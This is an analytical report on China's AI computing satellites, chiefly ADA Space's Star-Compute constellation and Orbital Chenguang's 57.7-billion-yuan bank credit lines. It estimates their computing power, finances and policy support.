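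Data too large to download is a harder problem for Europe, and ESA's archive doesn't solve it. An onboard filter can cut the volume, but it keeps only what its designers thought worth keeping, so scientists can't later search the discarded images for something else. If foreign companies owned the only computers in orbit large enough to process everything, a European operator would have to share its raw data with them or lose some of it. This is the strongest version of ESPI's argument, but it still depends on large computing satellites that nobody has launched.

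Military users have both problems, and an enemy may also jam or destroy their ground stations. NSDPI reports that China has begun to integrate orbital computing into its military-space doctrine through the Three-Body constellation. European armed forces would be among the last customers to trust a foreign operator with their images, so if Europe had no computing satellites of its own, they would probably do without orbital processing. They would keep control of their data but might react more slowly than an opponent that could process its own in orbit.

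European ownership would reduce these risks but wouldn't end Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. Russell (2026), in *European Tech Leaders Flag Reliance on Foreign Chipsets*, reported from an industry event in Bremen that Europe's space companies still rely on processors from abroad. A supplier that stopped selling chips couldn't easily switch off those already in orbit, but Europe would struggle to replace them as they wore out.

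Rockets are a more immediate problem. On December 5, Euronews' *'SpaceX is a gatekeeper'* (2026) reported an industry chief's warning that Europe could end up with satellites it cannot launch. That would affect every kind of European satellite, including any built to avoid depending on foreign computers.

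## The Three-Body constellation and other Chinese computing satellites

Most of the computing satellites China has in orbit come from one company, ADA Space of Chengdu. It launched twelve on May 14, 2025 and eight more on October 14, 2026. On November 13 it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The listing required it to publish its accounts, orders and approvals, so outsiders can check its plans more closely than those of most Chinese space startups.

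### Two names for the same satellites

The twelve satellites launched in May 2025 belong to two projects. Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute in Hangzhou, started the Three-Body computing constellation. ADA Space counts the same satellites as the first group of its own Star-Compute program.

The often-quoted target of 2,800 satellites is part of Star-Compute. China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* describes both ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab as working toward it. *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, attributes the plan to ADA Space alone. ADA Space's October satellites are Star-Compute's second group, and it isn't clear that Zhejiang Lab has any part in them.

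The partners also describe different purposes. Zhejiang Lab wants to process satellite images. Li Chao, a chief engineer there, says in China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) that one imaging satellite can produce 0.1 petabytes of data a day. More than 3,000 of them could be in orbit by 2032, producing 300 petabytes a day, which would take about 100,000 servers on the ground to process. The daily total is probably an upper limit, since the European Space Agency expects its whole Earth-observation archive to reach 500 petabytes in 2035, less than two days' output at Li's rate.

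ADA Space is aiming for a broader market with Star-Compute, which would be a cloud service for users on Earth. The company's executive vice-president, Wang Yabo, presented it in January 2026 as a network for AI agents, including autonomous vehicles and drones, as Ma reports in *China firm outlines plan for space-based computing network for AI agents*.

ADA Space probably owns none of the first twelve satellites. A research institute in Zhejiang, almost certainly Zhejiang Lab, ordered two satellites from the company, along with payload services for ten. Customers own the other ten, and ADA Space had rights to their data only until February 2026. So far the company has built its constellation mainly by selling satellites and linking them.

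### How much computing the first twelve provide

All twelve satellites fly in the same orbital plane and carry laser terminals for communicating with each other. ADA Space, citing the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, puts their combined computing capacity at up to 5 POPS.

The total of 5 POPS seems too low because ESPI gives 744 TOPS for each satellite. But ADA Space's previous payload had only 248 TOPS, a third as much. Four satellites with the newer payload and eight with the older one would total 4,960 TOPS, or about 5 POPS. A mix like this would explain the discrepancy, but ADA Space hasn't published the actual one.

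A single Nvidia H100, the ground processor that Starcloud flew in November 2025, is rated at about 2 POPS for 8-bit whole numbers. Nvidia also advertises nearly 4 POPS for the same format, which applies when the chip can skip half of a model's weights because they are zero. ADA Space doesn't give the number format behind its 5 POPS. If it is 8-bit, as is usual for chips of this kind, the whole constellation has the computing power of about two and a half H100s, or about one and a quarter if the company's figure also assumes that half the weights are skipped.

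A standard AI server on the ground holds eight H100s, so the twelve satellites together have less than a third of one server's computing power. Starcloud-1 has 40% to 80% of their combined capacity. By the July 2026 count, China had twelve times as many computing satellites as the United States, but a much smaller lead in computing power.

China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* reports that the laser links run at 100 gigabits per second and that the satellites can share a computing task. That speed is a hundredth of what Google's Suncatcher team thinks a tightly coupled cluster needs, though it would be ample for passing images or finished results between satellites. Reports of the October 2026 launch still describe coordinated computing across several spacecraft as a possibility to be tested, so the first group probably hasn't done much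 of it.

### What ADA Space has tested in orbit

ADA Space uploaded Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from China's Alibaba, to its satellites in November 2025, China Daily reported the following January. By then the model was doing practical work in orbit, according to China in Space. By mid-February, Chinese state-affiliated media were reporting ten AI models aboard the constellation.

Running Qwen3 shows that the satellites can handle a modern language model and accept new software after launch. It is weaker evidence of their computing power, because Qwen3 comes in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the smallest can run on a phone.

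taibo.cn's *Global space computing power race* dates another test to January 2026, when the satellites analyzed images in orbit in real time. This is closest to what Zhejiang Lab wants them for.

In March a joint laboratory of ADA Space and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used the satellites to control a humanoid robot on the ground, according to *国星宇航闯关港交所* (2026), an analysis of ADA Space's prospectus by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). A person gave an instruction in ordinary language, computers in orbit processed it, and the robot acted on the result.

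According to Deng, ADA Space announced in April that its system for controlling agents on the ground had passed 19 technical tests run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. This appears to be the system that controlled the robot.

The academy is separate from ADA Space, so the tests are better evidence than the company's own claims. But the academy organized the forum where Wang presented Star-Compute, and it belongs to the industry ministry. China in Space reports that the ministry had agreed to promote the constellation to smaller businesses. Passing 19 tests also means little without the response times and failure rates.

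The harder part of controlling robots from orbit is having a satellite available whenever one is needed. Earth turns beneath a satellite's orbit, so most places pass under a single orbital plane only about twice a day. Twelve satellites in one plane can support a scheduled demonstration, but a self-driving car would need satellites in many planes, or relays to reach satellites out of view. Satellites would also have to offer some advantage over a processor in the car or a server nearby.

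ADA Space was clearly early to run large models in orbit, but the evidence that it trained one there in 2024 is weak. China in Space says that an ADA Space satellite trained a language model in orbit in September 2024, fifteen months before Starcloud did. However, the headlines of the news reports it cites refer only to "large-model tests", which could mean running a finished model. When ADA Space announced its October 2026 mission, Deng described training in orbit as a step beyond deploying models trained on the ground.

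### The October 2026 launch

The eight satellites of the second group launched on a Zhuque-2E rocket built by the Chinese company LandSpace. They carry computing payloads, laser terminals and Earth-observation instruments. ADA Space plans to use them to train foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and to test faster laser links, large deployable radiators and a 10-kilowatt-class liquid cooling system.

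The cooling system could be the most useful of these, since heat forced the small research satellite BUPT-1 to stop computing within two hours. In a liquid-cooled design, a pump moves heat from the processors to panels that unfold after launch. Ten kilowatts of cooling is enough for about fourteen H100s.

The 10-kilowatt cooling system is small compared with the American plans. SpaceX's AI Sat Mini design has ten times as much power for its processors. The eight Chinese satellites may not each generate 10 kilowatts, and some may not carry the full cooling system.

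The second group may have far more computing power than the first. ADA Space expected each of its 2026 satellites to carry a new payload of at least 10 POPS, twice the capacity of the first twelve satellites combined. If all eight satellites in the second group received it, the group has at least 80 POPS, sixteen times the capacity of the first group, launched seventeen months earlier. At 8 bits, 80 POPS is equivalent to about 40 H100s, which would fit in five ground servers.

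No results from the training or cooling experiments had appeared by early December, less than two months after launch. This isn't surprising, since operators usually spend the first weeks checking a satellite's basic systems. The launch proves that ADA Space can build and deploy the hardware. The main open question is whether the cooling works at full load for months.

ADA Space's next five satellites left the production line in Taizhou on November 13, the day the company listed, according to *国星宇航“星算”计划03组卫星顺利下线* (2026), a notice from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). The company planned to launch them soon and link them with both earlier groups.

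Even so, the constellation is growing more slowly than some observers expected. Early in 2026, China in Space thought ADA Space would triple it to 36 satellites within the year. The five new satellites would bring it to 25. The company also lost two experimental satellites in January, when the rocket carrying them failed.

### Sixty approved, 2,800 planned

ADA Space's published totals range from 20 satellites to more than 3,000, depending on whether they refer to hardware, permission or ambition:

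| Star-Compute satellites | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| In orbit | 20 | November 2026 |
| Approved by China's planning agency | 60 | February 2025 |
| Planned first phase | 100 | By 2028 |
| Planned for commercial service | About 1,000 | Before 2030 |
| Planned full constellation | 2,800 | Before 2035 |
| Covered by ITU filings | 3,156 | No completion date given |

The approval that lets ADA Space build satellites covers 60 of them. ADA Space received it in February 2025 from the National Development and Reform Commission, the government agency that must approve satellites before a company produces them. The company started production soon afterward and must finish all 60 within 30 months of that start, so the deadline should fall in the second half of 2027.

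China in Space refers to "an approved 2,800", which seems to confuse this permission with the company's ITU filings, which don't authorize manufacturing. ADA Space says that even the first 100 satellites depend on further approvals from the commission. Earlier reports gave 2027 as the date for those 100, so the plan has slipped by about a year.

The company can probably build 100 satellites by the end of 2028. 凤凰网 reports that it plans to build 16 in the rest of 2026, 36 in 2027 and 60 in 2028. With the 20 already in orbit, the total would be at most 132, but some of the 16 may have since been launched and already be counted in the 20. The company would pass its approved 60 satellites during 2027 and need new permission well before the schedule ends.

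The target for 2030 is much harder to believe. To have 1,000 satellites in orbit by the start of 2030, ADA Space would have to launch nearly 870 in 2029, more than fourteen times its planned output for 2028. All of China put 377 spacecraft into orbit in 2025. ADA Space doesn't build rockets, so it also has to compete for launches with GW and Qianfan, two Chinese internet constellations that each plan more than 10,000 satellites.

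Reaching 2,800 by 2035 would then take another 360 satellites a year, not counting replacements. The satellites have a design life of three to five years. Even if all of them lasted five, ADA Space would need 560 new ones every year to keep the full constellation running.

The full constellation would also be small by the standards of data centers on the ground. Deng reports that ADA Space plans to use 2,400 of the satellites to run AI models and 400 to train them. If each used 10 kilowatts, all 2,800 would draw 28 megawatts, less than 3% of a gigawatt. ADA Space could use more powerful satellites by the time the constellation is complete, and its roadmap includes a payload of about 100 POPS. But even very large numbers of the current design would do little for a country short of electricity for AI.

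### Who pays for the satellites

ADA Space's revenue rose from 507.5 million yuan in 2023 to 702.7 million yuan (about $103 million) in 2025, while its annual net loss grew from 139.3 million to 255.9 million yuan.

Until recently the company made most of its money from related services and from turning satellite images into three-dimensional models of cities, which it sold for urban management, tourism and games. This work brought in 63% of its revenue in 2025, and satellites brought in 37%. In the first half of 2026 satellites became the larger business, with 58% of revenue, although total revenue fell by 6.3% and the company lost another 151 million yuan.

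Those satellite revenues come from building spacecraft for customers. 凤凰网 compares ADA Space to a building contractor that pays for the work up front and then waits for clients to pay. The article concludes that onboard processing already earns money, computing for other companies' satellites has barely begun, and data centers in orbit are still far off. The plan to rent out computing like a cloud provider depends on owners of other satellites paying for it regularly, and nobody knows yet how many will.

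The company has few customers, and most are connected to the state. Five customers provided 91.1% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Only 7.1% of satellite customers ordered again, so the company has to find new ones almost every year. State-owned customers and projects accounted for 73.1% of its trade receivables, and it took 611 days on average to collect payment.

ADA Space's customers and shareholders give a better idea of Chinese state support than policy announcements do. Local governments and state companies buy its products, and funds linked to several of the same regions own its shares. The news site ifeng (凤凰网) puts an April 2026 financing round at 3.55 billion yuan, about $520 million, and lists investors backed by Guangdong, Qingdao, Chengdu and Taizhou alongside private firms such as Sequoia China. Local state-backed investors often want factories in return, which may help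 explain why ADA Space has facilities in several cities, even though this isn't necessarily the cheapest way to build satellites.

Less money came from the stock market. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026) reports that ADA Space raised HK$750 million, about $96 million, by selling shares at the bottom of its price range. The shares fell slightly below the offer price on the first day. The company will spend about a quarter of the net proceeds on a research and testing center in Shenzhen and over a third on research.

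The Bank of China's Sichuan branch also granted ADA Space a credit line of 5 billion yuan (about $731 million) in October 2025, according to China in Space. The limit is seven times the company's annual revenue, and given its losses, ADA Space might struggle to repay anything close to the full amount.

Orders are the strongest sign of demand. ADA Space had contracts worth 3.475 billion yuan for 114 AI computing satellites when it listed, according to *国星宇航港股上市 太空算力进入估值新阶段* (2026), a note on the Chinese financial website 中财网. That is an average of 30.5 million yuan, or about $4.5 million, per satellite. For this price a customer might get the computing power of about five H100s, plus a spacecraft, laser terminals and probably a camera. The purchase makes very little sense unless the customer needs the computing to be in orbit.

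ADA Space's customers may not all follow through. The company had orders for 37 satellites in June and signed contracts for another 77 over the next five months. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, ordered two, which shows some interest from a private buyer. Delivering all 114 would take until the end of 2028, and ADA Space's customers could take considerably longer to pay.

### Other Chinese satellites with computers on board

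On September 20, 2026, CAS Space, a rocket company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, launched S·AIDC-1, which headlines called an AI computing satellite. The company S·AIDC built it, and its payload is a camera and an AI computer that analyzes the images, according to Yicai Global's *China’s CAS Space Sends AI Computing Power Satellite Into Space* (2026). CAS Space says analyzing images in orbit cuts the wait for useful information from hours to minutes. S·AIDC-1 is an example of onboard processing, like Europe's Φ-sat-2.

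North University of China-1, which reached orbit on November 7, does a similar job. *China Advances Orbital Intelligence with Dual Launches of Defense and Edge Computing* (2026) calls its computer a "spaceborne artificial intelligence supercomputer", but the satellite uses it to filter its own photographs and video. University researchers in Shanxi province built the satellite as the first test craft for the planned Taihang constellation.

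CUHK-1, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, comes closer to a shared service. It runs a reduced version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek, and its designers want it to receive data from other Hong Kong satellites, process it and send the results to their operators. China in Space also lists six recent Chinese imaging and radar satellites that use AI on board, mostly to pick out objects of interest. Since August 2025, astronauts on the Tiangong space station have had an AI assistant that Zhejiang Lab helped develop.

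Counting only satellites designed to compute for other spacecraft or users on the ground, China had about two dozen in orbit in November 2026:

| Satellites | Builder | Launched | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSD-18 | ADA Space | February 2024 | 1 |
| XSD-21 and XSD-22 | ADA Space | September 2024 | 2 |
| First Star-Compute group (Three-Body) | ADA Space | May 2025 | 12 |
| Second Star-Compute group | ADA Space | October 2026 | 8 |
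| CUHK-1 | Chinese University of Hong Kong | By early 2026 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **24** |

The total includes the fifteen older ADA Space satellites on the assumption that they are all still in orbit, as they were in the spring. NewSpace Index's figure of twelve for the end of July leaves out the three that ADA Space launched in 2024. Adding S·AIDC-1, North University of China-1 and the six imaging and radar satellites would bring the total to 32, and a complete list of Chinese satellites that process their own data would be longer.

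Most of the computing power is probably on the eight newest satellites. If all eight carry the 10-POPS payload, the two Star-Compute groups have at least 85 POPS combined, about as much as 43 H100s at 8-bit precision. On the ground, those chips would fit in six servers and draw about 30 kilowatts.

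## Orbital Chenguang and its bank credit

The €7.4 billion in European headlines is credit that Chinese banks offered to Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology, a startup usually called Orbital Chenguang. By early December 2026, the company had one test satellite in orbit, and nobody had reported that it had drawn on the credit.

### The institute and the company

The company was founded in December 2024. It was the first commercial project from the Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology, which controls it, according to the Shanghai financial daily 上海证券报's *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*. Zhang Shancong directs the institute and is the company's chairman and chief scientist. Reports don't always distinguish the company from the institute. 付 (2026), in *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功*, credits the company with the overall design of the test satellite, while Beijing Daily credits the institute.

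Beijing's city government has sponsored the project from early on. *Beijing Institute to Build China’s First Space Computing Center* (Tang, 2025) reports that the city's science and technology commission and the body that runs the Zhongguancun science park announced the institute's plan for data centers in orbit in November 2025. By the following April, the institute had at least 140 million yuan (about $20.5 million) from the city and the computer maker Lenovo, according to China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed*. In May 2026, four investment funds bought shares in the company, including Beijing's funds for AI and for commercial space, which made the city a part-owner.

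The institute also leads a consortium that started with 24 companies and research bodies. It had grown to 54 by November 2026, Beijing News reported.

### A gigawatt by 2035

The plan is for several data centers in a dawn-dusk orbit at 700 to 800 kilometers. Each would draw about one gigawatt and hold around a million AI chips. China in Space describes the final system as sixteen spacecraft joined by lasers. Construction would take three phases:

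| Years | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | Test satellites and a first constellation with 200 kilowatts and 1,000 POPS, to process data gathered in space |
| 2028–2030 | A second constellation for users on the ground, and methods for assembling large structures in orbit |
| 2031–2035 | Mass production of satellites, which would dock in orbit to form the gigawatt-scale centers |

The first phase is modest compared with the capacity Beijing is adding on the ground. Beijing Daily reports that data centers in the capital added 22,000 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second) in the first half of 2026, or about 1,000 every eight days. The city's figure probably also uses a more demanding number format than the first phase's.

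The plan becomes hard to believe in its second phase. Tang gives the target as 400,000 petaflops by 2030, as much computing power as all the data centers on the ground in China had in late 2025. The first phase is planned at 5 POPS per kilowatt. At that ratio, the 2030 target would take 80 megawatts, or 400 times the power planned for 2027. More efficient chips would reduce that, but Orbital Chenguang would still have to go from a few dozen small satellites to something like a large ground data center in three years.

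### Chenguang-1 in orbit

The satellite company Spacety built the test satellite, Chenguang-1. A Lijian-1 rocket launched it with four other satellites on July 24, 2026, about half a year later than the institute had planned.

Chenguang-1 weighs about 400 kilograms, generates at most 6 kilowatts and carries a server with eight AI processors. Its rated capacity is 25,000 TOPS, or 25 POPS, at 4-bit precision, according to Beijing Youth Daily. Most reports about Chinese satellites omit the precision. Chips that support both 4-bit and 8-bit operations usually manage half as many at 8 bits, which would give Chenguang-1 about 12.5 POPS, roughly the capacity of six Nvidia H100s. That is more than twice the combined capacity of the first twelve Three-Body satellites, if their 5 POPS is an 8-bit figure.

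The satellite's main purpose is to test parts for bigger ones. It has solar cells that concentrate sunlight and a flexible radiator made with graphene. According to Zhang, the radiator sheds 500 watts per square meter, so 6 kilowatts of heat would need 12 square meters and a gigawatt 2 square kilometers. The 500-watt figure is plausible, a little above what one face of an ideal panel emits at room temperature. Zhang also reports all the main systems passed their tests in orbit, but the published results don't include how long the server can run at full load.

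In late November the institute opened the satellite to outside researchers. By then the satellite had run six AI models for users including China Mobile's research institute and Spacety, and had done some training as well as inference. Chenguang-1 therefore fully qualifies as a computing satellite, which brings the Chinese total from 24 to 25. The same rocket carried Jitianxing A-04, a computing satellite that Zhejiang Lab developed with several partners. If it also serves outside users, the total is 26.

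A city official gave Beijing Youth Daily a higher figure of 39 satellites in orbit with AI computing on board, counting only those that Beijing organizations operate or helped develop. That number presumably includes many satellites that only process their own images.

Supplying one gigawatt would take about 167,000 satellites like Chenguang-1. Zhang said before the launch that the computing capacity was "not large" but that the institute had to "take this small step first". The institute plans to work on a second-generation test satellite in 2027, which leaves little time to complete the 200-kilowatt constellation due the same year. The constellation would require 33 satellites of Chenguang-1's size.

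### What the company announced in April

On April 20, 2026, three months before the launch, Orbital Chenguang announced the credit, worth 57.7 billion yuan (about $8.4 billion), along with a sale of new shares to eight investment firms.

Orbital Chenguang had sold shares twice more by the end of June. It hasn't disclosed how much it raised in any of the three sales, but we can roughly estimate the June round from its registered capital. This is the face value of the shares that owners have subscribed for, and startup investors normally pay far more than that. When a Baidu fund and other investors joined in June, registered capital rose from about 9.54 million to 10.02 million yuan, according to the financial site JRJ, so the new shares made up just under 5% of the company. To raise 1 billion yuan from them, the company would have needed a valuation of 21 billion yuan, or about $3 billion.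 It had no satellite in orbit at the time, so the June round was probably well below 1 billion yuan.

China in Space names twelve banks behind the credit, including two of China's largest, the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China, and smaller ones such as the Bank of Hangzhou. 上海证券报 describes the 57.7 billion yuan as a total of strategic credit agreements and letters of intent. Some of the banks may therefore have signed only letters of intent, and the company hasn't said how much of the total comes from each type.

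### From a credit line to a loan

A document on small-business lending from China Guangfa Bank's Shanghai branch lists the usual steps: a credit application, approval, a contract, drawdown and repayment. A strategic credit agreement generally comes before most of these steps. In it, the bank sets a limit and says it is willing to finance a certain kind of business. This is a weaker commitment than a loan contract, though stronger than a letter of intent.

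To borrow, Orbital Chenguang would have to request a specific sum for a stated purpose, such as building a group of satellites. The bank would examine how the company expected to repay the loan and what security it could offer. If the bank approved, the two sides would sign a contract, and the company could draw the money once it met the conditions.

Those checks would be difficult for Orbital Chenguang to pass on its own. It makes no profit, and a satellite is poor collateral because the bank can't repossess it. At 3%, interest on a fully drawn line would cost 1.7 billion yuan a year, about two and a half times ADA Space's 2025 revenue. Banks also tend to want borrowers to put their own money into a project. If they required a fifth of the cost, a common minimum for industrial projects in China, the company would need more than 14 billion yuan of its own to use the whole line.

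A guarantee from the city or a large state company would change this, since the bank would then rely on the guarantor's ability to repay, but no report mentions such a guarantee.

The credit line also far exceeds the cost of anything the company could build soon. ADA Space's customers pay an average of 30.5 million yuan per satellite. At that price, the 33 satellites needed for the first phase would cost about 1 billion yuan. A Chinese rocket designer told Yicai that launching to a 500-kilometer orbit costs about 40,000 yuan per kilogram, which would add roughly 500 million yuan. Larger satellites might change the total, but a credit line of 57.7 billion yuan only makes sense for the later phases, which start in 2028 at the earliest.

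### Why banks sign

A bank that signs pays out nothing until it approves a loan, so it loses very little if the startup fails before borrowing anything. If the startup succeeds, the bank has a head start in winning its deposits, payments and later borrowing.

Banks also have political reasons to sign. Many of the twelve are state-owned or have large state shareholders, and the national and Beijing city governments both want to build up the space industry. Caixin's *Chinese Lenders Chase Commercial-Space Boom* (2026) reported in July that commercial lenders were increasing credit to the sector, so some space companies are probably getting loans. Companies with regular launches or paying customers are much easier to lend to than a startup with a plan for 2035.

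Banks have given very different companies credit lines of nearly the same size, which suggests that they don't base the limits closely on each borrower's needs or ability to repay. Orbital Chenguang's total averages 4.8 billion yuan per bank. ADA Space, with annual revenue in the hundreds of millions of yuan, got a line of 5 billion yuan from a single bank. In September 2026, the Agricultural Bank of China and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China each signed a line of 5 billion yuan with the developers of another constellation, Space String.

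Space String's first stage is also much smaller than the full plan. Its developers, Star.Vision and Dongfang Xinglian, plan more than 1,000 satellites, using SpaceX's Starmind as a point of reference, but for the next two or three years they mainly want to add computing to ordinary imaging satellites. Yicai reports that the first stage of the credit is 500 million yuan from each bank, a tenth of the headline amount. The banks have set this money aside to support the project, but Yicai doesn't mention any payment.

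### How credit became investment

The exaggeration began in April, before Euronews and Realtid covered the story, when 上海证券报 listed the agreements and letters as progress in "debt financing". Euronews used the same term in August. The term is misleading for a credit line, because a company has no debt until it borrows.

China in Space correctly described the money as strategic credit lines in its text, but its headline read "Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed". On April 22, Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) called the credit lines "financing commitments" and then "funding", and linked them to a Chinese strategy of putting state capital into private industry. Realtid's summary later said China was investing billions, which misrepresented the banks' offer to consider loans as government spending.

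Each change was small, and "commitment" is a reasonable translation for some credit lines. Orbital Chenguang has not announced any right to require banks to lend it the $8.4 billion, but a reader used to Western loan agreements would naturally assume it has one. Under many of those agreements, a bank must lend up to the limit if the borrower meets agreed conditions, and may charge a fee for keeping the money available.

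### No sign of a loan so far

Shunhao, a listed packaging company that owns part of Orbital Chenguang, has had to answer questions about it all year. At a September 16 investor meeting, a shareholder suggested the business was five to ten years from making money. Shunhao's managers said again that they were confident in it but gave no timetable. They referred another shareholder's question about when the second satellite would launch to Orbital Chenguang.

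Shunhao's share price then rose so quickly in late November that stock exchange rules required a statement. In its December 1 filing, Shunhao warned that Orbital Chenguang was an early-stage company that was not yet profitable and might take a long time to find a market. The filing lists component reliability, heat, power and communications as unsolved problems, and it doesn't mention any bank loan.

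The coverage of the November conference at which the institute presented Chenguang-1's results doesn't mention any borrowing either. This doesn't prove there was none, because Orbital Chenguang is a private company and Shunhao wouldn't necessarily have to report a modest loan to a business it only partly owns. A loan of several billion yuan would be harder to leave out of a warning about the company's finances. Most likely, Orbital Chenguang has drawn little or none of its credit, and shareholders and the city have paid for its work so far.

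### A ledger of Chinese money

Several other startups have announced funding for computing in orbit. Zhongke Tiansuan, also known as Comospace, raised "hundreds of millions of yuan" in March 2026, according to Caixin's *Chinese Data-Centers-in-Space Firm Raises Fresh Funds* (2026). It wants to have 10,000 Chinese-made AI processors in orbit by 2030. Its next step is a two-satellite demonstration with two partners by March 2027.

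Bailing Aerospace has reportedly raised tens of millions of yuan. Nayuta Space reportedly plans 12,500 satellites, more than four times as many as ADA Space, but it is unclear how much funding it has. *天使轮系列融资落地，一苇宇航加码太空AI基础设施赛道* (中金在线, 2026) reports that Yiwei Aerospace completed four funding rounds within a year. China in Space also reports that Xingyong Space, in Chengdu, increased its capital to 218.6 million yuan, which appears to be registered capital.

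The table gives amounts in millions of yuan. It counts "hundreds of millions" as 200 to 900 and "tens of millions" as 20 to 90. A dash means no amount is known.

| Organization | Equity raised | Registered capital | Public grants | Credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital Chenguang | Three rounds, undisclosed | 10 | – | 57,700 |
| Astro-future Institute | – | – | At least 140, including Lenovo's share | – |
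| ADA Space, 2026 only for equity | About 4,200 | – | – | 5,000 |
| Space String developers | – | – | – | 10,000 |
| Zhongke Tiansuan | 200–900 | – | – | – |
| Bailing Aerospace | 20–90 | – | – | – |
| Xingyong Space | – | 219 | – | – |
| Yiwei Aerospace | Four rounds, undisclosed | – | – | – |
| Nayuta Space | – | – | – | – |
| **Total disclosed** | **4,400–5,200** | **229** | **At least 140, part of it private** | **72,700** |

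Adding the columns together would be wrong. Part of what investors pay for new shares becomes registered capital, so registered capital overlaps with equity, and the credit lines may never turn into loans.

The ledger also leaves out companies that serve the whole space industry, including two covered in a Securities Times report carried by 凤凰网 in August. Emposat, which runs ground stations, had raised nearly 2 billion yuan. The rocket company i-Space had received nearly 1 billion, mostly from investment firms owned by banks. Both companies may eventually work for orbital data centers, but counting them as investment in computing would add nearly 3 billion yuan to the equity column even though the money added no processors. The i-Space deal shows that Chinese banking groups are willing to put actual money into space companies.

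### Billions of yuan, but not of euros

Three borrowers have credit lines totaling 72.7 billion yuan, or about €9.3 billion. Orbital Chenguang holds nearly four-fifths of that, and there is no evidence that any of the three has drawn a large loan.

Disclosed equity investment reaches billions only in yuan. In euros, it totals between €570 million and €670 million. Most of it comes from one ADA Space funding round in April, which 凤凰网 reports was worth 3.55 billion yuan. That figure should be treated with some caution because it is almost five and a half times what the company raised on the stock market seven months later. Without that round, the total falls to between 0.9 and 1.6 billion yuan, or at most about €210 million.

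The undisclosed rounds would have to add more than 10 billion yuan to bring equity to €2 billion. That is very unlikely for a few young companies, since the one with the most satellites and customers accounts for about 4 billion yuan. The larger unknown is how much state bodies such as CASC and Zhejiang Lab spend from their own budgets, which could be much more than the startups have raised.

Spending on hardware already in space is much lower. If each of the 26 Chinese computing satellites had cost ADA Space's current average price, the total would be about 790 million yuan, or roughly €100 million. That total excludes launches, ground stations and research. The price used is probably too high, because many of the satellites are older and less powerful than those ADA Space now sells.

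## China's national and city programs

Companies and laboratories build China's computing satellites, but since January 2026 officials have surrounded them with plans, studies and committees. None of the four main national measures orders anyone to build an orbital data center or gives a budget for one:

| National measure | Date | What it is | Money for orbital computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASC's gigawatt proposal | January 29, 2026 | A state company's plan | None disclosed |
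| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | National plan approved by the legislature | No amount given |
| Study of a computing constellation | Announced April 3, 2026 | Feasibility study by the defense-industry administration | None disclosed |
| Space Computing Working Committee | June 3, 2026 | Industry forum under ministry guidance | None disclosed |

The industry ministry's research grants are small, but cities have been bolder. Shanghai has announced two constellations and Hefei one, while Beijing has opened an innovation center and owns part of Orbital Chenguang.

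### One clause in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan sets China's priorities for 2026 to 2030. The UN Environment Programme's database entry, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development*, classes the plan as policy, and it isn't a law in the ordinary sense.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions computing in space in one clause, at the end of an item on satellite internet. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, the government promises an "integrated space-air-ground comprehensive service system combining communications, navigation, sensing, and computing". An item on commercial spaceflight includes research on "high-power energy systems" and "general-purpose satellite-borne computers". An orbital data center would need both, but so would many other satellites.

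The plan's separate item on a nationwide computing network covers supercomputers, AI computing and public cloud services but does not mention orbit. Space computing is also missing from the examples of future industries, which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators concerns space.

Planners set numerical targets where they had a definite program in mind. The box containing the clause on space has targets of 500,000 advanced 5G base stations and a million fast fiber ports, but none for computing satellites. The clause gives ministries and cities a reason to support the field but leaves open how much anyone should build.

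### CASC's gigawatt proposal

On January 29, CASC announced plans for "gigawatt-level space digital infrastructure" that would combine computing, storage and data transmission, CGTN (2026) reported. According to Chinascope, CASC presented the plans at a Shanghai conference held under the guidance of China's space agency and the commission that oversees central state companies. CASC is the official "chain leader" for commercial satellites, which means the government expects it to organize the other companies in the supply chain.

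Summaries of the plan are public, but the full text apparently isn't. Most foreign reports trace back to the state broadcaster CCTV. Developing Telecoms' *China plans to launch space data centres over next five years* mentions an earlier CASC policy document from December 2025.

That headline makes the gigawatt sound like a target for 2030. CGTN says only that CASC intends to "plan and promote" several new fields during the five-year period, including space tourism and asteroid resources. *China's space economy finds its centre of gravity*, by the law firm HFW, describes the roadmap as a set of deliverables for 2030, but its list of CASC's commitments for that year includes processing data in orbit and does not mention a gigawatt. SpaceNews' *China eyes space resources, space tourism and on-orbit digital infrastructure* treats the announcement as a statement of strategic intent, without confirmed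 funding or schedules.

This is the most sensible reading. Even Orbital Chenguang's own schedule leaves gigawatt-scale centers to the 2030s.

### A feasibility study and two committees

The closest thing to a national construction project is a feasibility study of a "space-based intelligent computing constellation" by the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense. Yu Guobin, a deputy director in the administration's commercial space department, announced the study at an industry conference in Beijing on April 3. The administration had held a kick-off meeting and expert panels, according to Xinhua's *China starts feasibility study for space-based intelligent computing constellation* (2026). Yu gave no number of satellites, budget or completion date.

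Yu gave two main reasons for the constellation. Data centers on the ground are running into limits on energy, land and cooling, and satellites can't send their data down fast enough, so users get less than 10% of it processed in real time. The second problem calls for onboard processing or a modest shared network, so only the first would justify gigawatts of computing in orbit. Until the study ends, it's unclear which kind of constellation the administration has in mind.

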